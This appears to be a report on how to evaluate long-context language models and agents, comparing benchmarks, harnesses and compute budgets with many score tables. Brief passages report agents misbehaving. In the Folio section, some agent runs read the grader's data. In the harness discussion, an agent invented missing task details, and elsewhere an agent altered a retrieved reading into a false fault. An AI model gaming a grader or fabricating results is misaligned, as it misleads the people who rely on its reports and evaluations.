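| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68% | 48% |

The position of the facts in the text affected two of these models. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew the right conclusion only about half the time when the facts were in the middle, but did better when they were near the end. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on stated facts dropped to about 80% at the exact midpoint. Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle", and a test that always puts the facts near the end would miss it.

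The wording of the prompt can matter as much as position. GPT-5 mini invented fewer answers when the prompt instructed it to admit ignorance if the text didn't contain the answer. But its accuracy on stated facts in the longest input fell from 89% to 72%, because it also declined to answer questions that the text did answer.

A high score on the basic test is weak evidence that a model reads long inputs well, because the question repeats the needle's words. "Harlow warehouse" occurs in only one sentence, so a keyword search could also find the answer. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a report on 18 models, warns that near-perfect needle scores have led people to assume models handle long inputs equally well on other tasks. It found that performance became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

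### Harder needles

RULER, a benchmark from 2024, hides several needles in a text and adds variable tracking. A text might contain "A = 5120" near the start, "B = A" much later and "C = B" near the end, and the model must list the variables that equal 5120. The last two statements don't contain the number, so the model has to follow the chain. These tasks are now too easy for leading models. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens and found that they scored close to the maximum on a selection of tasks from RULER and a similar benchmark, HELMET.

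NoLiMa makes keyword matching harder by using needles that share few words with the question. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, give this example:

- Needle: "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years."
- Question: "Which character cannot eat Brandade?"

The model has to know that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish. Banerjee and colleagues extended the benchmark by adding a second needle that supplies this general knowledge and asking the models to cite the lines they used. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 cited each needle at least 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first in 65% of cases and the second in 21%. That doesn't prove it missed the second needle, since it may have already known what brandade contains.

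Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried a second needle that contradicted general knowledge, so that a model relying on memory would get the answer wrong. The share of correct answers fell from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

In MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the needles are nearly identical. The model gets a long conversation in which a user asks several times for the same thing, such as a poem about rivers. It then has to reproduce, say, the second of these poems. Every poem fits the description, so only the order identifies the right one. The table gives scores on version 2 with eight needles, from two secondary sources, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and CodingFleet (2026).

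| Model | Input length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 million | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |

CodingFleet reports that Gemini 3 scored 99% with a single needle at a million tokens, so a single-needle test would not have revealed this result. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half of what its predecessor did, so an evaluator can't assume that a newer model reads long inputs better.

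According to *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), the official score is a ratio that measures how similar the model's text is to the correct text. A model that reproduces the wrong poem can still earn some credit for the words the two poems share, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that the model got 76% of the questions right.

### Questions about the whole text

In all these tests, most of the text is irrelevant. Some questions depend on nearly every line, as when a manager asks whether complaints have become more common since June. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, test this by filling the context with short texts from existing classification datasets, each with a date and a user number. If the texts were reviews, the questions might be:

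- Are more of these reviews positive or negative?
- How many of the reviews by users 1042 and 2210 are positive?
- Did positive reviews become more common after June 1?

The labels aren't in the text, so the model has to judge each review and then count. Each judgement is easy on its own, because Bertsch and colleagues removed every text that two weaker models both misclassified. Most models still scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens. A second set of questions uses transcripts of people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, where the model may have to count dice rolls across as many as 24 episodes.

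Some of the low scores come from responses that never gave an answer. DeepSeek R1 did worse than random guessing on the classification questions, and 56% of its responses that Bertsch and colleagues sampled contained no answer. The model tended to label the texts one by one until it ran out of tokens.

The scoring rule also makes long inputs look harder. A numerical answer that is off by d scores 0.75ᵈ, however large the correct number is. A count that is 2% too high therefore scores 0.75², or 0.56, when the correct count is 100, but 0.75²⁰, or 0.003, when it is 1,000. Reporting the error as a percentage as well would help show whether counting gets worse with length.

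Yen and colleagues test whether a model can keep track of changes. One task has 100 tables, each with three balls hidden under five cups. The input lists one swap after another, such as "On table 58, swap cups 2 and 5", and the model must say where the three balls on one table ended up. A person with pen and paper could do this perfectly. Random guessing puts a ball under the right cup one time in five. With 512,000 tokens of input, the same models that did almost perfectly on RULER were often no better than naive guessing on this task and two similar ones, about piles of coins and a list of market orders.

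Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve these tasks with code, and they gave reasoning models about 16,000 tokens to think. One Qwen model wrote out the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens at swap 817. As with the running totals of five-letter words, the result matters mainly for work that an agent can't hand to a program, such as reading a supplier's emails to work out which of its earlier invoices are still valid.

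### Realistic documents

LongBench v2 uses longer and more natural material, including sets of documents, past conversations and code repositories, according to *TrajLong* (2026). All its questions are multiple choice. A question in this style might include a lease with three later amendments and ask which of four dates is the earliest the tenant can end it.

Multiple choice makes grading simple, but it can make a model look better than it is. Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* with LongCodeBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about long computer code. With 32,000 tokens of code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 80.5% right when it could choose from four options and 42.5% when it had to write its own answer. With 512,000 tokens, the same change in format lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 76.6% to 44.7%. Guessing among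 four options gives 25%, and the model can use the options to work out what kind of answer to look for. Part of the difference may come from the judge model that graded the written answers. Still, the invoice agent has to find an amount without being given options, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to its work.

Banerjee and colleagues also have a realistic test with written answers. The model gets 11 research papers and a question that refers to one of them by its first author or a few words of its title. A judge model grades the answers. On the 38 questions answerable from the papers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 out of 1 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.67.

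### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the longest input at which it still meets a chosen standard on a particular task. The standard can be a fixed score, such as 80%, or a share of the model's score on a short input. The effective length is often much shorter than the context window.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral 7B, a small model with a 32,000-token window, school maths problems with irrelevant text between the facts and the question. They compared having the model answer directly with having it first copy out the relevant facts, then answer from the copy in a new, short prompt.

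| Irrelevant tokens added | Answered directly | Copied the facts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Suppose a model's effective length is the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its score with no irrelevant text. When the model answers directly, it needs at least 60.0% (0.85 × 70.6%) and already falls short at 3,750 tokens, so its effective length is less than that. When it copies the facts first, it needs 64.8% and passes at every length tested, so its effective length is at least 26,250 tokens. CodingFleet cites a rule of thumb that models can reliably use 50% to 65% of their window. On these problems, the model could reliably use less than 12% of its window when it answered directly and more than 80% when it copied the facts first.

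A model's effective length also depends on the standard it has to meet. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about real-world graphs, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% with 200,000 tokens, 64% with 500,000 and 60% with 922,000. If the standard is a score of 65%, its effective length is 200,000 tokens. If the standard is 85% of its score at 200,000 tokens, the pass mark is 60.35% and its effective length is 500,000. If the standard is 80% of that score, the model passes at all three lengths. None of the differences between lengths was statistically significant, so the effective length under a given standard depends partly on chance.

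A relative standard can also overstate a weak model's ability. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length in the same test. Its effective length by that standard would be at least 922,000 tokens, even though it got most of the questions wrong. Evaluators should therefore publish the score and margin of error at each length, not only the effective length.

### Finding the evidence and using it

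The agent's $540 mistake could come from not finding the correction or from finding it but not using it. Du and colleagues tried to measure the second kind of failure alone. They took problems that models could solve in a short prompt, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the middle with essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy the facts and the question word for word.

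Du and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, adding essays to bring the inputs to 30,000 tokens. The model copied the question text perfectly in 970 cases, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces. In one example, the question gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, then concluded that it couldn't work out x3 because x2 was unknown.

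Du and colleagues blocked two small models from reading the irrelevant tokens, so only the distance between the facts and the question changed. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers fell from 97% to 47%.

The effect was much weaker in larger models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and nothing on the additions, while Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths problems. Du and colleagues didn't run the copying test on these models, which sometimes refused to copy the text, so the claim of perfect retrieval rests on the two small models. The copying test also shows only that a model can find the facts when asked to, not that it found them while solving the problem.

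#### Whether the studies conflict

The title of Banerjee and colleagues' paper, which names retrieval as the problem, only seems to contradict this. "Retrieval" there mostly means using a search program to pick passages from a collection before the model sees them. For questions that needed two to four facts from 609 news articles, the ten top-ranked passages included at least one of the facts 82% of the time and all of them only 19% of the time. GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 questions correctly from those ten passages, and 86% when it got every article it needed, mixed with 20 others.

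Those two conditions differ in more than the search, because the program had to look through the whole collection while the model's input was guaranteed to include the right articles. The test with 11 research papers is fairer, since both methods used the same papers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 when it read all of them and at most 0.57 when it saw only selected passages. So the search program can miss facts, as Banerjee and colleagues found, and a model can fail to use facts in its input, as Du and colleagues found.

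Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, disagree with Du and colleagues more directly, arguing that the main difficulty is telling the right document from similar ones, rather than length alone. Their 483 questions come with similar but wrong documents, such as one about the right company but the wrong year. On questions that needed several documents, the best search program found all of them 80% of the time when the collection held 64,000 tokens, and 30% of the time when it held 326 million.

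These figures are for search programs, and Lin and colleagues didn't report how often language models found the documents. They graded the models' answers from 0 to 5, and Gemini 3 Pro's average fell only from 3.55 at 64,000 tokens to 3.28 at a million. The number of competing documents grew with the length, so we can't tell from the experiment which caused the fall.

#### Separating the two in practice

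An evaluator can separate a model's ability to find information from its ability to use it by giving the model three versions of the same problem. For the corrected invoice, the first version contains only the original message and the correction, and asks what the supplier is owed. The second contains all the messages and asks the model to quote the two relevant ones. The third contains all the messages and asks for the amount owed.

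| Two messages only | Quote from all the messages | Answer from all the messages | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Finding the messages |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Using them in a long input |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Understanding the correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Possibly a guess, or an incomplete quotation |

The case in the last row is common enough to matter. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B answered 28% of the two-needle questions correctly, but gave both the right answer and the right lines for only 8%. Asking for quotations can also change the result. Claude Sonnet and Gemini models scored 9 to 19 percentage points higher on long NoLiMa texts when they had to cite their evidence. To learn how the agent will do in ordinary use, an evaluator should therefore ask for quotations in a separate run.

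### The first few distractors

A distractor is text that resembles the needed information but doesn't answer the question. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured how the number of distractors affects accuracy at a fixed input length. Each input had one passage with the answer. The rest was a mix of distractors on the same topic and filler, which was either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky.

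In 128,000-token inputs, most of the loss in accuracy occurred while related passages were still a small share of the filler. For Qwen2.5 7B on one set of questions, raising that share from zero to 10% caused 58% of the total loss. If every related passage reduced accuracy equally, the figure would be 10%.

Gao and colleagues explain this by how models distribute attention. As a model writes each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a token in a related passage gets R times as much weight as one in an easy passage, and related passages make up a share p of the filler, then the weight on the correct passage falls to about

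1 / (1 + p(R − 1))

of what it was without them. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that find information, R averaged about 340. With p at 10%, the correct passage keeps only 2.9% of its original weight. Raising p from 10% to 100% only reduces that to 0.3%. Accuracy doesn't fall as steeply as the weight, but the curve has the same shape.

In tests by Gao and colleagues, removing distracting related passages from a long input improved accuracy mostly by shortening the input. They started with 131,000 tokens of mostly related passages and removed only those. They also started with mostly random passages and removed only those. Accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both cases until 47,000 tokens remained. Removing the related passages helped more only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the filler.

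That supports Du and colleagues' view that length itself hurts performance, at least for small models, and Lin and colleagues' view that similar documents also hurt it. Neither effect is certain to hold for newer models. *GraphNIAH* found no clear effect of filler type on Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna or a Qwen3.5 model, but its five types included essays, code and Wikipedia text, which are easier to rule out than a passage on the same topic.

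### What makes a search hard

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) varies five aspects of the task besides length. In the basic task, the model gets about 26,000 random eight-letter strings (roughly 128,000 tokens) and has to find five in a row that are in alphabetical order. A decoy is an alphabetical sequence with one pair swapped. With real words, it might be "bread, cedar, flour, eagle, grape", where "flour" and "eagle" are swapped.

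| What changes | Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Find five strings in alphabetical order | 97% | 62% |
| Amount of computation | Check each string separately for certain letters | 87% | 95% |
| Scope of the question | Find the longest alphabetical sequence | 23% | 12% |
| Decoys | Add eight decoys, scattered through the list | 1% | 0% |
| Arrangement | Put the same eight decoys near the right sequence | 98% | 70% |

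All of Claude's failures in the second row were refusals, so its score may understate its ability at that task. The fifth factor is the number of items to search, which can make two inputs of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings, so that 60,000 fitted into the same number of tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. (The 92% is higher than its score in the table because they let it write up to 128,000 tokens in this comparison.)

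The near-zero scores with scattered decoys call for some caution because the models could write at most 16,000 tokens in the main tests, and reaching that limit was the main cause of failure. But the limit doesn't explain all the failures. When Jain and Velingker gave Claude 64,000 tokens for five of the questions on which it had run out, it still ran out on some and refused to answer the others. When models did give a wrong sequence, even its first string was wrong, so the cause wasn't a copying error made after finding the right place.

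The decoys also lowered scores less in lists of words from real documents. Claude's score fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%. Tests with random strings probably overstate how much a few near misses would hurt an agent reading ordinary text.

For the invoice agent, an evaluator could keep the mailbox the same size and replace eight unrelated messages with near-copies of the corrected invoice, each with a different invoice number. The near-copies would be scattered through the mailbox in one version and placed next to the corrected invoice in the other. If the agent fails only when they are scattered, sorting the messages by supplier before it reads them may help more than a larger context window.

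## Testing agents whose context fills as they work

A model that answers questions about a long document gets all the evidence at the start, whereas an agent starts with a short request and has to decide what to read. The results of its tool calls then fill its context, as the invoice agent's 38 messages did, and most of that text may be irrelevant to its next step. If the agent searches badly, the evidence may never enter its context, which can't happen in a needle test because the evaluator puts the needle in the text.

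### One request, seven sizes of environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests how having more to read affects agents. It adapts 15 tasks from Toolathlon and enlarges each task's environment while leaving the request unchanged.

In one task, the agent must list a student's final exams in an Excel file. Some exam details are in announcements on Canvas, a website that universities use to run courses, and others are in emails. A program generates the courses, announcements and emails from templates. The evaluator chooses the number of courses, the share of details that arrive by email and the amount of irrelevant text, and can add exceptions such as courses without an exam.

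A script measures an environment's size by making the tool calls needed to read all the task's information and counting the tokens in the results. The seven sizes range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five random versions at each size, which gives 75 samples per size. The agents use local imitations of services such as Google Calendar and the online-shop software WooCommerce, so changes to the real services can't affect the tests. After each run, a script compares the final environment state with the correct one and gives a score of 1 or 0.

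The table gives results for four of the seven models. GPT-5.2 ran at medium reasoning effort.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
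| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 24 points in the smallest environments and trailed it by almost 7 in the largest. The order reversed between 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, though the exact crossing point is uncertain because Claude's lead at 96,000 tokens came from a single run. An evaluator who tested only small environments would have picked the model that did worse in the largest ones.

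Part of Claude's decline comes from its smaller context window. When a run exceeded the window, the harness dropped the oldest text. At the largest size, Claude's runs averaged 1.84 million tokens, more than nine times its window, so it kept losing results and fetching them again. But truncation can't explain most of the decline for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, because their runs averaged 158,000 and 142,000 tokens, well within their windows.

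A larger environment can also mean more work, which the benchmark doesn't separate from the effect of a longer context. An agent with 100 exams to enter has more chances to make a mistake than one with ten, even if context length has no effect. For the invoice agent, an evaluator could run one series of tests that keeps the same six qualifying invoices and adds only irrelevant messages, and a second that adds qualifying invoices too. A decline in the first series couldn't come from having more rows to enter.

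### Four kinds of failure

Zeng and colleagues read the trajectories and found four kinds of failure that were rare in small environments. They give a traced example of each but don't report how often each occurred.

- The agent fails to combine information from several sources. In the exam task, it ignored the exam details in the emails and never looked up the course identifiers on Canvas, so its timetable contained only the exams from the announcements.
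- It forgets an instruction. The request said to record the results of a website experiment in an existing file without changing the column names. The agent replaced "A_conversion %" with "A_conversion_pct" and failed. Zeng and colleagues write that it hadn't inspected the file, but the trace they print includes a call to read it.
- It stops looking too soon. Asked to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria, the agent fetched the first 100, found no matches and stopped. The shop had more than 200.
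- It changes a fact it has already found. The agent retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 for machine M006, which was within the normal range. When it later wrote code to produce a report, it entered 2.46 and reported a fault that didn't exist.

The last of these would be hard to detect from the final file alone, because 2.46 is a plausible reading. An evaluator has to compare that value with the original tool result.

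### Why the number of tool calls levels off

An agent should generally need more tool calls as its environment grows, unless its tools can process more records at once. GPT-5.2 averaged 24 calls per run in environments of 8,000 tokens and 46 at 96,000, but only 42 at 256,000. Most of the other models' call counts levelled off too. GPT-5.2's tool results contained more tokens than the environment's measured size in the smallest environments, but less than half that size in the largest.

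The shop example suggests why, since the agent treated the long first page of results as the whole catalogue. Zeng and colleagues describe agents as becoming "impatient" as their context fills, and the models that retrieved more text tended to score higher.

Claude was the exception. Its calls rose from 57 at 96,000 tokens to 94 at 256,000. Zeng and colleagues attribute its heavy tool use largely to truncation, which forced it to repeat earlier calls. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly an agent explored. A better measure is the share of relevant records that it read or processed at least once. An agent that uses a database query to add up 10,000 sales may have covered them all even though it read only the total.

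### Keeping the context small

Harnesses can reduce the amount of text in the context in several ways. Zeng and colleagues tested six of them at the 128,000-token size:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Delete old tool calls and results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Delete old reasoning | 37.3% | 28.0% | 12.0% |
| Replace the history with a summary | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
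| Tell the model how much space is left | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Let the model save notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Let the model call tools from code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

Deleting old tool results led to only one or two more successes in 75 runs. This is weak evidence against the method, because for GPT-5.2 and Gemini the deletion started only when the context reached 200,000 tokens. Without deletion, their runs averaged 141,000 and 101,000 tokens, so many probably never reached that threshold.

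Calling tools from code was the only method that helped all three models substantially. In a stock-checking task, the model wrote a program that looped through every page of products and kept only the products with too little stock. The full list never entered the context, and the loop couldn't stop after the first page by mistake. The method raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0%, or to 49.3% with Anthropic's version of the method.

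More elaborate agent software can lower a model's score. Claude's score fell to 26.7% with the Claude Agent harness, which can start additional agents to handle parts of a task. On some Canvas tasks, Claude started agents without the tools they needed, used up much of its context and later invented some of the missing details.

### Moving text out without losing it

Deleting or summarising text can remove something the agent needs later. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests VISTA, a system that lets the agent move parts of its context into files and read them back. VISTA also shows the agent what its context contains, how large each part is and how much space is left.

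With Gemini 3 Flash at the 128,000-token size, VISTA solved 50.7% of LOCA-bench tasks. The plain agent solved 22.7%, an agent that deleted old tool results 26.7%, and one that used summaries 29.3%. Without the list, VISTA's score fell to 37.3%, and the agent moved text out of its context 255 times but retrieved it only 57 times. With the list, it moved text out 69 times and retrieved it 105 times. Models are poor at judging the size of their own context. Without the list, four models' estimates had median errors ranging from 43% to 84%.

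The plain Gemini agent scored 84.0% at the smallest size in this study but 64.0% in Zeng and colleagues' tests. Comparing methods within one study is therefore safer than comparing results across studies, even when the studies use the same benchmark and model.

An agent can also decide when to summarise. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *ACM*, gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, one tool for summarising its history and another for querying the stored original. The tools raised its accuracy on the research questions of BrowseComp-Plus from 57.0% to 63.5%, compared with about 61% when the harness forced it to summarise. Training the model to use them raised accuracy to 72.7%, but that training used other questions from the same benchmark. On DeepSearchQA, which the researchers kept out of the training, it added only two points.

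### LOCA-bench with newer models

Newer models do much better on LOCA-bench. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, August 2026) compared four ways of managing the context with Qwen3.8-Max. One of them, the paper's own system, Scroll, stores the full history outside the context. The model writes code to search the history, and only what the code prints enters the context.

| Method | 128K | 256K |
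|---|---|---|
| Summarise the history | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Remove old text and let the agent retrieve it | 88.0% | 66.7% |
| Call tools from code | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Scroll | 89.3% | 86.7% |

At 128,000 tokens the method made little difference, but at 256,000 the two methods that used code led by about 20 points. Scroll beat ordinary tool calls from code by only one run, so most of the benefit came from using code. The paper's headline claim is a 37.4-point lead over the best published agent, but the systems compared were built on different models, so the lead is little evidence about Scroll itself. Kimi K2.7 with Scroll scored 32.0% at the largest size.

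Real agents may also carry text over from one job to the next. In their paper *Folio*, Ruan, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated this by running 75 LOCA-bench tasks in five sessions of 15, so each agent started most tasks with the history of earlier ones. All the agents used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers' system, also called Folio, saves every tool result outside the context and replaces older results in the context with short entries that the agent can use to retrieve the originals.

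Folio solved 66 tasks, compared with 54 when the same software had the model summarise its history. Shortening the context typically took 0.6 seconds with Folio and 101 seconds with a summary. Claude Code solved 59 tasks and OpenAI's Codex 57, but Folio's leads over them weren't statistically significant.

Some of the successes may not be genuine. LOCA-bench scans for runs in which the agent read the grader's data. The scan flagged eight of Folio's runs, nine of Claude Code's and 27 of Codex's, and Ruan and colleagues kept all of them in the scores.

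### Questions about ready-made trajectories

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the tested model the record of a guessing game played by a program, so the model doesn't decide what to read. The player has to identify a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the game shows which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. The model answers questions about the record, which is between 32,000 and 4 million tokens long. There are 32 types of question and 800 samples at each length.

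Half of the question types replace the names with codes such as "Item_84", so the model can't rely on what it already knows about Pokémon. When models had to work out the hidden item from all the clues, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30% to 40% on the shorter records with real names. With codes, nearly every model scored close to zero.

The records also come in two formats. In one, the search tool returns only the items that fit every condition. In the other, it returns a full list for each condition, so a record of the same length contains fewer but longer results. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on records of 128,000 tokens.

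| Question about | Tool results | Tokens the model must go through to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's feedback | Long | 536 | 68.2% |
| The game's feedback | Short | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| The tool results | Short | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| The tool results | Long | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls as questions require more reading, even though every record is the same length. But the questions also differ in other ways, so these four figures aren't enough to show that the extra reading causes the drop.

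Fang and colleagues also tried four systems that store or summarise the history and retrieve parts of it. None did better overall than the same model, Qwen3-30B, with the full history in its context. This game is hard for such systems because every clue can matter, while a LOCA-bench agent can safely ignore much of what it reads. An evaluator should therefore test a memory system on the kind of work it will support.

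### Longer projects

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, tested agents on projects such as building a board game one feature at a time. The benchmark has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios. Each scenario has one to five tasks, and the results of earlier tasks affect later ones. The researchers put the average at 90 tool calls and a million tokens per scenario, but usage varied widely among models. GPT-5.2 used 3.4 million tokens in 89 rounds of tool calls, and Grok 4.1 Fast used 1.2 million in 37.

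AgencyBench is better evidence about long projects than about full context windows, because its token totals count the conversation again each time the harness resends it. The harness does this at every step, so an agent whose context stays at 20,000 tokens can process a million in 50 steps. GPT-5.2 averaged about 38,000 tokens per round.

GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5%. Models with private weights averaged 48.4%, and those with public weights averaged 32.1%. If an agent scores below 60% on a task, a simulated user tells it which criteria it failed and why, which is more precise feedback than most customers give. Allowing a second round of this feedback raised the share of tasks on which GPT-5.2 reached 60% from 28.1% to 53.1%, while DeepSeek V3.2's share stayed at 9.4%.

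AA-Briefcase gives agents much messier material. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks from four fictional business projects, each lasting several weeks. The material includes nearly 2,000 files, more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. An agent might have to find the right sales figures and make a board presentation from them in up to 500 turns. But each task is a separate run, and the agent doesn't see its own earlier work. The benchmark therefore tests how well an agent can find and use information from a long project, but doesn't test whether it can sustain its own work over several weeks.

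When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that depended only on the prompt and about 40% of those that depended on at least five files. These models most often failed by missing a requirement, sometimes one hidden in the files. Weaker models more often overlooked the relevant files or produced nothing usable.

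More recent models appear on the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a rating of 1,811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,781. Gemini 4 Neon had 1,697. Each rating has a margin of about 10 points either way, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The rating combines the share of criteria met with direct comparisons between models' work, so it ranks the models without showing how many tasks any of them completed in full.

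## Choosing the harness and the compute budget

Changing the harness raised Qwen3.8-Max's score on LOCA-bench's largest tasks by about 20 points. The compute budget also affects scores, so a score measures the model, harness and budget together. The budget includes every limit on the agent's processing, such as its token limit, reasoning effort and number of attempts. The right harness and budget depend on what the evaluator wants to know.

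| Question | Harness | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these models is better? | The same for every model, and preferably more than one | The same limit for every model, high enough that few runs reach it |
| What is the most this model can do? | The best one available, chosen on separate tasks | Raised until the score stops improving |
| How will this product behave? | The product's own, with the same version and tools | The limits that customers will have |

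A bookkeeping firm that wants to buy the invoice agent needs to know how the product will behave, so it should test the agent with the firm's own mail tools and the spending limit it plans to set, even if the agent would score higher with another harness. A safety team that wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack needs to find the most the model can do, because an attacker can pick any harness. A low score with a poor harness would be falsely reassuring.

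### One model read five ways

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, tested how much the harness matters when a model works through a long text. Their inputs, of roughly 65,000 to 120,000 tokens, are short enough for a model to read in one go. There are four tasks:

- Constraint search: find the five people out of 160 who meet every condition in a list, such as working nights and eating fruit. The evidence is scattered, and the wording may differ, so that a passage mentions watermelon but not fruit.
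- Contradictory memos: find the 15 memos out of 700 that conflict with the others. If one memo says Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101 and another says she teaches on Monday at 9, a memo that puts the Algebra 101 teacher on Friday at 2 must be wrong.
- Program tracing: follow an eight-step calculation through 320 records of earlier computations. The result of one step can determine what to look for in the next.
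- Matching programs: find the five pairs among 200 programs that do the same thing, without knowing that there are five.

An answer earns credit only if it is exactly right, so a model that finds 14 of the 15 memos scores zero. Each attempt had a budget of 3 million tokens, and text counts against that budget again every time the harness resends it.

Pham and colleagues compared direct reading, in which the model gets the whole text in one prompt, with four harnesses. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent keep the text in files and let the model search them and run scripts. RLM splits the text into pieces and processes them with additional model calls. ReAct gives the model a tool that searches by meaning. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy and cost per problem.

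| Task | Direct reading | mini-swe-agent | RLM | ReAct | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint search | 58% ($0.69) | 42% ($0.32) | 44% ($0.66) | 32% ($1.40) | 56% ($1.72) |
| Contradictory memos | 44% ($1.17) | 100% ($0.58) | 92% ($7.23) | 6% ($2.77) | 10% ($3.11) |
| Program tracing | 94% ($0.65) | 88% ($1.02) | 76% ($1.47) | 82% ($0.87) | 96% ($1.37) |
| Matching programs | 44% ($0.78) | 42% ($1.34) | 2% ($7.86) | 52% ($2.68) | 0% ($5.41) |
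| Average | 60.0% ($0.82) | 68.0% ($0.82) | 53.5% ($4.30) | 43.0% ($1.93) | 40.5% ($2.90) |

With mini-swe-agent, GPT-5.6 Sol collected the facts from the memos in a table and wrote a script that combined them and checked every claim. This raised its accuracy from 44% to 100% and halved the cost. The cost fell because the model wrote only 13,000 tokens per problem with the script, compared with 44,000 when it read the memos directly. Its output tokens cost $20 per million, five times as much as its input tokens.

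OpenCode also gives the model files and scripts, yet its accuracy on the memos was 10%. The model often reread memos or checked overlapping batches in separate calls. A list of a harness's tools therefore doesn't show how well a model will use them. ReAct's searches returned related memos but often missed part of the chain of facts needed to find a contradiction.

Every harness did worse than direct reading on constraint search. Pham and colleagues don't explain why mini-swe-agent lowered accuracy from 58% to 42%, but the token counts suggest that the model read too little. It used 181,000 input tokens per problem, and reading the text once takes 107,000. A keyword search for "fruit" would miss a passage that mentions only a watermelon. Another model, GLM-5.3, used six times as many tokens in the same harness and scored 66%, up from zero with direct reading.

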